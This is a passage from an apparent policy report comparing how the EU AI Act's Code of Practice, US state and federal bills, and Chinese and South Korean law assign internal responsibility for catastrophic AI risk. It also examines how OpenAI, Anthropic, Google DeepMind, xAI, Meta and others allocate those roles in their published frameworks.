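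Article 55(2), as it stood in July 2026, lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears (reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). It reserves the presumption of conformity with the Act for harmonised standards, so following the Code is evidence of compliance but not conclusive. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says instead that following the Code creates that presumption.

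A code needs official backing before a provider can rely on it. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published assessments that found the Code adequate. Twenty-six companies had signed the Code by then.

For a signatory, breaching the Code is different from breaching the Act. Quillmere could assign all four responsibilities correctly and still breach Article 55 if its head of product released the model that helps beginners write malware without adding safeguards. If it left the chief risk officer's post empty for six months, it could no longer cite the Code as evidence on that subject, but the Commission would still have to show that Quillmere had failed to assess or mitigate systemic risk. In practice the Code matters more than this distinction suggests, because the Commission has announced that when supervising signatories it will focus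 on whether they keep their commitments.

A company that signs may not be bound by later versions. The preamble to the March draft said that signatories would have to sign any updates. Torchio and Goodger expect a review by 2027 at the latest and want it to restore the whistleblower protections. A company that disliked a stricter Commitment 8 could presumably refuse to sign the new text and take the route open to non-signatories.

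### What a non-signatory has to show

A non-signatory such as Meta must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". These need not include the Code's four responsibilities or anyone like a chief risk officer, but the company has to show that its own way of managing systemic risk works.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code. A provider that does this has to address Measure 8.1 in some way. It might explain that it has no separate risk officer and that a group of senior executives decides on every release, then give evidence that the group receives the test results and has delayed launches because of them. Soder and Prović think that alternative means may face greater scrutiny, and that the Code shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. A company that never accepted Commitment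 8 can therefore still face questions based on it.

Until 2026, Article 56(6) of the AI Act also let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law, and give it "general validity within the Union" (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the original text). The Act never explained that phrase. On the strongest reading, every provider would have had to demonstrate compliance through the code, including those that had not signed it.

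The amended Article 56 no longer contains that power. The AI omnibus, which revised several parts of the AI Act, removed it. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Parliament and the Council adopted the omnibus in June 2026. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The change removes the most direct way to make Commitment 8 binding on Meta. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, although Article 56(6) no longer provides for approval. The sensible reading is that "approved" means assessed as adequate, which is how the Commission's guidelines had already treated the Code.

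### Whether Commitment 8 goes beyond the Act

Torchio and Goodger report that some experts think the Code overstretches the principles of the AI Act. Commitment 8 is an obvious target for that criticism, because EU legislators have regulated companies' internal organisation explicitly in other provisions. Article 41 of the Digital Services Act does so, and Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for sorting job applications, to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. Article 55 has no such requirement, so a provider's lawyer could argue that legislators left it out deliberately and that a code meant to help apply the Act cannot add it.

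The reply is that assigning responsibility is part of the duty in Article 55(1)(b), because a company cannot assess or mitigate a risk unless particular people do the work and someone has the authority to act on what they find. Recital 114 suggests that the legislators agreed. The Code is also voluntary, so no provider has to accept its version of the duty.

The reply is convincing for the general duty in Measure 8.1 to define clear responsibilities. A provider that could not tell the Commission who decides what to do about a dangerous test result would struggle to show that it mitigates systemic risk. The reply is much less convincing for the detailed conditions. Article 55 does not imply that oversight must belong to a board committee, or that the executive who monitors risk may not run research. Those arrangements are sensible, but others could also keep risk under control, and the drafters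 accepted this by making them conditions for a presumption.

The fact that the Code is voluntary is a weaker answer for non-signatories if the Commission judges them against Commitment 8. A signatory has little reason to go to court over a text it chose to sign. The dispute is more likely to arise if the Commission finds a non-signatory's compliance inadequate mainly because of how the company is organised.

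## What do laws in the United States, China and South Korea require?

The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill requiring AI developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance, but neither state has that requirement today. California's governor vetoed the first bill in 2024. New York's governor signed the second in December 2025, but an amendment removed the requirement three months later. Chinese regulators can fine individual managers under cybersecurity and data law, a power that California's and New York's AI safety laws do not provide. South Korea places its safety duty for very large models on the company.

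### SB 1047 and the officer's signature

California's SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, roughly what the Code calls a Framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses passed that August, would also have required the developer to make sure its staff followed the protocol, including by "designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance by employees and ...".

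The bill's timing was stricter than the Code's. Quillmere, the hypothetical developer, would have needed its responsible people in place before the first training run, whereas the Code's deadlines run from notification and release. But the bill made senior personnel responsible only for whether staff followed the protocol, and did not require anyone to be responsible for the risk itself. It also allowed a head of research to hold the post, which the Code's presumption rules out for the monitoring executive at a large company.

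An outside auditor would have checked each developer every year from 2026. The audit report would have had to assess in detail the developer's "designation and empowerment" of these senior personnel. Because this included empowerment, an auditor could have reported that Quillmere had appointed a risk officer who had no power to delay a launch. Commitment 8 addresses the same danger less directly, through its rules on resources.

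The bill would also have required developers to send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first putting a model to use and every year. The statement had to assess the harm the model could cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent it. It also had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the testing behind the statement and any third parties the officer relied on.

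An earlier version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), from April 2024, required an annual certification "under penalty of perjury", with the same rule on who had to sign. An officer who knowingly certified something false could have gone to prison for perjury. The final text dropped the reference to perjury and contained no separate penalty for the signing officer, although other laws on false statements might have applied.

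If a violation caused death, injury, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty from the company of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Failing to designate anyone would also have broken the law, but if no harm or imminent threat followed, the Attorney General could probably have obtained little more than a court order to comply.

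Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He did not discuss the senior personnel or the officer's signature in his veto message.

### How New York lost the clause

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It contained the same clause as the California bill, except that it required the safety protocol, rather than the developer, to designate people. An earlier print of the bill, the New York State Senate's S. 6953-A, requires that the protocol "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance".

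That print required developers to publish the protocol, so the public might have seen at least which post was responsible. Developers could redact names to protect employees' privacy, but the Attorney General could ask for a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The print also provided for an annual outside audit that covered the "designation and empowerment" of senior personnel, in the same words as SB 1047.

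Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and negotiated changes with legislators. The amending bill appeared on 6 January 2026 and she signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, removes the clause. It repeals the original article and replaces it with one that does not mention senior personnel. The new article also has no outside audit requirement and no section protecting employees who report dangers. Most of it follows California's later law, SB 53, almost word for word, so the clause was probably dropped because New York adopted California's text, and there may never have been a specific objection to it.

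New York's duty to designate senior personnel may have been in force, on paper, for about a week in March 2026. The original act was due to take effect in the middle of that month, 90 days after it became law, and the amendment that postponed it to 1 January 2027 came about a week later.

Many published summaries still describe the older text. One in the National Law Review lists designating senior personnel among the act's requirements. Readers can most easily tell which version a summary describes by its definition of large-scale harm. The threshold was death or serious injury to 100 or more people in the original act, and is more than 50 in the amended act.

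### What SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch.

California and New York both place the governance duty on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53* (2025) lists "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" among the subjects the framework must cover, and New York's law uses the same words. California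 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. New York's wording might help its Attorney General reject a vague paragraph, but neither law requires the framework to name a person or even a post.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
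| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services can penalise missing or false disclosure statements |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for disclosure failures |
| People named to the state | None | Three contacts |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

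The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. New York's original act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

A developer must comply with its own framework, so any promise it makes there is enforceable. Suppose Quillmere, a large frontier developer, states in its framework that a chief risk officer reviews every release. If Quillmere leaves the post empty and releases a model anyway, it has broken its framework and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. If Quillmere promises only "appropriate senior review", the same conduct may be lawful. Quillmere can also abolish the post if it publishes any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The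 law therefore gives companies a reason to describe their governance loosely. The ban on materially false or misleading statements limits this only slightly, because a vague description can be accurate.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. A July 2025 version of the bill would have partly addressed this problem by requiring annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the enacted law does not require them.

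SB 53 defines one group of responsible people in its whistleblower rules, which protect employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". How a company assigns responsibility can therefore determine who is protected. If Quillmere gives risk duties to a team of six, an engineer outside that team who notices a dangerous test result may not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

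Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses. METR's sample Framework has a similar rule. A director who received such a report would find it hard to claim ignorance later. SB 53 does not penalize directors who ignore a report, but the record that they received it could matter in a lawsuit under other laws.

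### New York's three contacts

The amended RAISE Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which must include the names and contact details of a primary, a secondary and a tertiary contact. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed but leaves out the contact details.

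The contact's legal responsibility is to receive government inquiries, so Quillmere could name a lawyer who has never seen a test result. Even so, the rule gives officials someone to call after an incident, which the Code does not require.

The new office prescribes the form of the disclosure statement, and the act allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Those powers would seem to let it ask who is responsible for carrying out the framework. Requiring the company to appoint such a person would be harder to justify, since legislators removed that requirement from the act.

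### The clause returns in Illinois

Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require annual independent audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the act. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

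The old clause reappears in the audit requirement, under which the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for such implementation". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the act does not otherwise define internal controls and that "such implementation" appears to mean implementing the developer's framework. The developer must send a redacted copy of the audit report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

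Requiring an auditor to assess a company's designation assumes that the company has made one, but this is weaker than directly requiring the company to designate someone. If Quillmere had designated nobody, the auditor would have to report the gap, but the Attorney General might still struggle to show which provision Quillmere had broken. The audit may still have more practical effect than a bare duty to designate someone, because a developer could satisfy that duty with a job title, while an outside auditor will ask whether the responsible people have any power.

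### Federal bills and pre-emption

No comparable federal law appears to be in force. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed only one enacted statute on 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on intimate images published without consent. An executive order sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

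The most detailed proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), combines several of the states' provisions. It would require a large developer to publish a framework that covers internal governance, as in California, and to register three named contacts, as in New York. An auditor would assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" each year, as in Illinois. The bill developed from the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares that draft with the state laws.

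The bill would also require a signed certification, but from an outside assessor. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess their risk management at least every six months. The lead assessor would certify that each report was accurate and that the organisation was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. SB 1047 gave the job of signing to a senior officer of the developer. An outside assessor is more independent than an officer but can't order the company to delay a launch. The sponsors' summary mentions no certification by a developer's officer.

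Individuals could be punished under one part of the proposal, its emergency provisions. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and wilful violations of these provisions would be crimes, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office. The summary does not specify whether prosecutors could charge executives as well as the company. Under general federal law, a person who wilfully causes or assists a federal crime can be punished for it, so an executive who told staff to keep a suspended model running would probably be at risk, though an executive who had allowed the danger to develop before the order would not be.

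The civil penalties are much larger than the states' because they accumulate daily. A developer that broke its own framework could owe up to $1 million a day. If Quillmere had promised to appoint a risk officer and left the post empty for 180 days, it could in theory owe up to $180 million. Violating an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day.

A bill text from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office takes a different approach. It includes liability for developers and deployers that harm businesses or consumers, which would give companies a financial reason to manage risk but let them decide who does so.

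Any of these proposals could also change what states may require, because federal law can override state law (pre-emption). The White House has tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to the IAPP. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 and the other state laws stand unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

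The FRONTIER Act would bar state rules on frontier AI transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary says the ban covers "new substantive obligations", which might suggest that existing laws could continue, but it lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that this is narrower than the June draft, which would have restricted state rules on AI development generally. The bill would change internal responsibility only modestly, because it keeps the three contacts and the audit of senior personnel. A state would find it much harder to defend restoring SB 1047's signed statement, because a court could treat the statement as a transparency obligation.

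### China's fines on responsible managers

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires every network operator to determine who is responsible for network security. Network operators include companies that provide services over a network, so the law covers the developer of an online chatbot. Operators of critical infrastructure must also set up a dedicated security team and run background checks on the person in charge.

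Later Chinese laws and rules also require companies to designate responsible people. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies that handle "important data" to specify a responsible person and a management body. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of the same year, a company that handles personal data above a set volume must appoint a protection officer and give the officer's name and contact details to the authorities. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, make the provider responsible for algorithm security and require it to have suitable staff and procedures. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms, and registration includes naming a person responsible for algorithm security.

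Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the fines for failing to meet basic network security duties. For an ordinary operator, the regulator can start by ordering the company to correct the problem, warning it or imposing a small fine on it. The regulator can fine individuals only if the company refuses to comply or harm follows.

| Result of the breach | Fine on the company | Fine on each directly responsible person |
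|---|---|---|
| Refusal to correct, or harm to network security | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Serious harm, such as a massive data leak | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan |
| Especially serious harm, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 200,000 to 1 million yuan |

The maximum personal fine is roughly $140,000. It falls on managers and other staff directly responsible for the breach, who need not include the person the company designated. If Quillmere's security chief asked for money to fix a weakness and the chief executive refused, a regulator could find the chief executive directly responsible. This makes scapegoating less likely, provided the regulator investigates who made the decision. The Personal Information Protection Law adds a stronger sanction for serious breaches, a temporary ban on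 working as a director, senior manager or protection officer.

These laws cover catastrophic AI risk only in part. A developer that let intruders steal its model might well have breached its network security duties, and its managers could then face fines. But if a model helped a user design a biological weapon, that would not obviously be a network security failure, even if the company had skipped its safety tests. The 2026 amendments added an article on AI that supports research and calls for better ethics rules and risk monitoring, but it describes the state's role and assigns no duties to developers' managers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, but it is guidance and carries no personal fines.

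### South Korea's safety duty and domestic representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the life of AI systems trained with more computation than a threshold set by decree. They must also have a risk management system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in California and New York, and adds conditions on how advanced the system is and how widely its risks could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights.

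This duty could cover catastrophic risk because it applies to very powerful systems, whatever their use. But the act does not define catastrophic harm, and it lets the company choose who runs the risk management system.

A foreign company with no office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets one of several thresholds, such as total annual revenue of 1 trillion won or an average of one million daily users in the country. The representative, which can be a company, submits the safety results to the ministry. If the representative breaks the relevant rules, the law treats the foreign company as having broken them. Like the authorised representative under the EU AI Act, the domestic representative gives officials a point of contact but does not identify the manager who controls the risk.

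South Korea's rules for "high-impact" AI, which covers uses such as hiring and lending, come closer to making a named person responsible. The draft decree that the government published in 2025 required companies to publicly post the name and contact details of the person supervising such a system. These rules apply because of how a system is used, so they don't cover a frontier model merely because it is powerful.

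The maximum administrative fine under the act is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The ministry can fine a company for neglecting its safety duty only if the company disobeys an order to correct the problem.

### The four strengths compared

The table ranks each law by its strongest duty about responsibility inside the company. China ranks highest because its laws allow fines on individuals, although those laws are the least connected to catastrophic AI risk.

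| Law or bill | Strongest duty | What the duty involves | Reach to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Assignment and naming | Senior personnel responsible for compliance; a senior officer signs a statement to the Attorney General | Direct |
| California SB 53 | Description | Published account of internal governance practices | Direct |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Assignment | The safety protocol designates senior personnel | Direct |
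| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Description, with limited naming | Published account of governance; three contacts for official inquiries | Direct |
| Illinois SB 315 | Between description and assignment | An auditor assesses the designation and power of senior personnel | Direct |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Naming, with possible punishment | Three contacts; wilful violations of the emergency provisions are crimes | Direct |
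| China's cybersecurity and data laws | Punishment | Companies designate responsible people; regulators can fine directly responsible managers | Partial, mainly through security failures |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Description for its safety duty | Companies report on risk management; a representative may be a company | Possible, but not defined |

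## How have developers allocated these responsibilities?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Code, have published a good deal about who handles large-scale risk. Each identifies a board that oversees this work and someone who approves releases. But neither company's policies on these roles make clear which executives are responsible for the risks or who tells the board whether the whole process is adequate.

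This does not show that either company has breached the Code. If a public document mentions no risk owner, the company may not have one, or it may have described the owner only in the full Framework that the AI Office sees. Public documents are better evidence of what a company is willing to commit to openly, and SB 53 makes promises in a published framework enforceable.

### A complete answer on paper

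METR's sample Framework assigns all four responsibilities to particular posts or bodies. If tests showed that a new model helped beginners write malware, a reader of the sample could tell who had to do what.

Even so, METR's allocation is a modest benchmark. In the November 2025 version, METR warns that it does not believe the text is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Commitment 1 of the Code requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework, so a signatory could copy METR's allocation, meet the presumption for Measure 8.1 and still fall short of the Code's other requirements. METR also had an easier task than a real developer, since it didn't need a head of research to agree to take responsibility.

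### OpenAI

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. It serves as the company's frontier AI framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of the Framework it prepares under the Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The new document applies the relevant parts of the older one to specific legal duties.

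OpenAI assigns responsibility for complying with SB 53 to an American company, OpenAI OpCo LLC. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the group's systemic-risk models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. Its board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it decides to release models.

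OpenAI covers oversight by assigning it to the whole board of its Irish subsidiary, not to the committee or independent body that the presumption calls for. It is also debatable whether the subsidiary's directors can oversee work that mostly happens elsewhere in the group.

The new document does not assign anyone to risk ownership, support and monitoring, or assurance. Its section on revisions allows the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's executive leadership to propose updates. The legal department runs the process and determines, with other staff, which updates the document needs to remain state-of-the-art. Material updates go to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI therefore has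 people who could plausibly fill most of the Code's roles, but being allowed to propose updates does not make them responsible for a risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets out who decides on safeguards. Suppose the malware finding came three weeks before a launch. As the Future of Life Institute describes the process, an internal Safety Advisory Group drawn from different parts of the company would review the evidence and recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, could accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee could then reverse that decision.

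This goes further than Commitment 8, which does not specify who approves a release. OpenAI used the process before releasing GPT-5. The advisory group examined the test results and concluded that one version had reached the "High" capability threshold, which meant that OpenAI needed safeguards in place before release. The Preparedness team compiled the report on those safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute.

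The advisory group and the Preparedness team assess the risk and check the safeguards, so they appear to fit what the Code calls support and monitoring. But the presumption requires at least one executive to hold that task, and an advisory committee is not an executive. The process also does not make the head of research or product responsible for the risk. If the safeguards against malware failed after launch, several groups would have reviewed them, but it would be hard to tell from the published documents which executive was responsible for making them work.

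The two documents also cover different risks. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. The 2026 document must also cover harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. The older framework's decision process may not apply to this risk, since the framework does not track it, and the newer document does not put anyone else in charge of it.

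On assurance, OpenAI promises to assess the 2026 framework at least once a year and to write a remediation plan if it finds it has not followed the Code. It does not specify who carries out the assessment or whether that person reports to a board. The outside audits it lists concern information security. An auditor can certify that a company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without assessing whether its tests for dangerous capabilities are good enough.

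### Anthropic

Anthropic also has two documents. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and said at the time that its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. The announcement lists the risks, capability tiers, security measures and incident procedures that the framework covers, but does not mention who is responsible for them. SB 53 requires such a framework to address internal governance, so the announcement is probably a poor guide to what the framework says about responsibility.

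Anthropic's voluntary policy is much more specific. Its first version, from September 2023, committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The post predates the Code by almost two years, so Anthropic did not design it to fit Measure 8.1. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, it described the Code as consistent with its existing policy, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

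The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026) makes an officer, "a designated member of staff", responsible for implementing it. The officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or release models, reviewing major contracts, making sure the work has sufficient resources, handling reports of non-compliance and interpreting the policy where its wording is unclear.

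Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft it and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They send the result to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust will be able to elect and remove a majority of the board.

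Anthropic identifies the bodies that oversee decisions, but they ordinarily hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. This looks like a change from 2025, when decisions under version 2.2 went to the board and the Trust "before moving forward", in the words of the Future of Life Institute. The current policy requires the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report only where Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. A stronger check is sensible there, because a company can use that argument to justify almost anything its competitors are also doing.

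The Trust has gained powers in other respects. Version 3.2, of April 2026, lets it request an outside review of a Risk Report and requires that it approve the reviewers, according to the version history (Anthropic, 2026).

The Responsible Scaling Officer is harder to place in the Code's scheme. Overseeing the policy and receiving reports of violations resemble support and monitoring, but approving a release is closer to ownership. To meet the presumption, an officer who did both would still need to have no role in research or products. Anthropic's policy does not require that, nor does it require the officer to be an executive.

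The policy does not name the officer either. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reported in 2024 that co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan had taken over the role from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. If Kaplan still holds both posts, and the chief science officer directs the research that produces new models, the monitoring condition would rule Kaplan out. Anthropic could solve this by designating a second executive for the Code's purposes, and it may have done so in the Framework it sent to the AI Office.

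The officer's remit may also be too narrow. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance document also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Anthropic's (2026) overview of its commitments, updated in July. A finding that a model teaches beginners to write malware would therefore fall under the compliance document. The Responsible Scaling Officer might well handle it, but the duty to implement the voluntary policy does not clearly cover it.

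Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to describing assurance. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The Code defines assurance as a view on whether the risk process is adequate, but Anthropic limits this review to procedure. A reviewer could confirm that the right two people had signed a Risk Report without assessing whether the tests behind it were too easy.

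In October 2024, after an internal review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The weak tests matter more than the delay, a simple breach of procedure, because they can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that both had posed minimal risk and, according to the same history, extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the failures, but it found them, assessed their seriousness and rewrote the rule itself. An independent assurance provider might have questioned at least the assessment.

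Outside review of Risk Reports would be better assurance, since the reviewers examine the reasoning and publish their disagreements. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. But the policy requires this review only when the Trust requests it, or when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research to a high degree and has redactions that prevent outsiders from judging the conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it by then.

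OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of the detail about roles in policies that they describe as going beyond the law. If Anthropic left the Responsible Scaling Officer's post empty, California's Attorney General could act under SB 53 only if Anthropic's compliance document also promised to fill it. OpenAI's case is less certain because its compliance document refers to the appendix on decisions for "additional detail". A court would have to decide whether that reference makes the detail part of the framework under SB 53.

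### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Most of the public evidence on these three companies comes from the Future of Life Institute, which compared their 2025 documents with the Code. SB 53 took effect afterwards, so newer documents may contain more.

At Google DeepMind, corporate governance bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches a threshold that signals possible danger. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the company is implementing its framework. The Future of Life Institute took these names from version 2.0 of the framework, although version 3.0 had come out in September 2025, so the councils' roles may have changed.

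Google DeepMind's councils do not clearly match one role in the Code. They could exercise oversight if they were independent enough of the executives, or help with monitoring if they included an executive from outside research and products. The comparison does not link them to the board of Google or of its parent, Alphabet. The description of the approving bodies uses "such as" and "and/or", so a reader can't tell which council would have to approve the plan for a model that writes malware. Google DeepMind mentions auditing only as an example of a safeguard.

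xAI has almost the opposite arrangement. The one chapter it signed contains Commitment 8, so it has accepted the whole of it. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI adopted the practice of designating "risk owners", who are responsible for proactively mitigating the risks assigned to them. This is the clearest use of the Code's idea of ownership in any of the documents. But the Future of Life Institute found no body that oversees the owners, no one who monitors them and no mention of internal or external audit.

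Whether xAI's risk owners would satisfy the Code depends on who they are. A safety researcher who is called a risk owner but has no control over training or release would be in the same position as Quillmere's chief risk officer in the allocation that fails. xAI also did not define how it decides to release a model, and it left open the possibility that expected benefits could outweigh the risks a test reveals. Weighing benefits against risks may be reasonable in some cases, but it makes it more important to know who makes that judgment.

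As a non-signatory, Meta does not have to use the four responsibilities. Under its July 2025 framework, a team assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. Research and product teams review the results, joined by a multidisciplinary group if needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more tests or stops it. The Future of Life Institute could not tell who was on the leadership team or who supported and monitored the process.

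Meta could perhaps defend this arrangement as an alternative means of compliance, since one group clearly makes the decisions. It would still have to tell the Commission who is in the group and, because its framework did not mention audit, how the company checks the process.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI

Microsoft and Amazon both published frameworks in February 2025, five months before the final Code. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy a frontier model. The framework is also subject to Microsoft's ordinary corporate governance, including internal audit and board oversight. Microsoft therefore has separate bodies for oversight and assurance, which many AI companies lack. It probably has both because they were in place long before it had frontier models. A general audit department still needs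 people who understand model evaluations before it can give the board a useful opinion on them.

Amazon's framework is more specific about who is told when a model exceeds a critical capability threshold. The evaluators report this to the senior vice president for the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards and decides on release. The senior vice president fits the Code's description of a risk owner well, although Amazon does not use that term, and the chief security officer could be the monitor. But receiving a report about a risk is a weaker duty than owning the risk, and the framework does not mention a board committee or an auditor for this work.

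Mistral AI also signed the Code, but it was not in the first wave of companies to publish frameworks after the 2024 Seoul AI summit. The main comparisons of those frameworks therefore offer little evidence of how Mistral allocates responsibility.

The table shows the clearest public allocation in each of the documents discussed. None of these entries names a person.

| Company and document | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance |
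|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance framework (May 2026) and Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Body: board of OpenAI Ireland | Not stated | Body: Safety Advisory Group | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Bodies: board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not stated, though the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve plans | Post: Responsible Scaling Officer | Partly stated: outside reviews |
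| Google DeepMind (2025) | Bodies: several councils, with no fixed choice between them | Not stated | Body: AGI Safety Council | Not stated |
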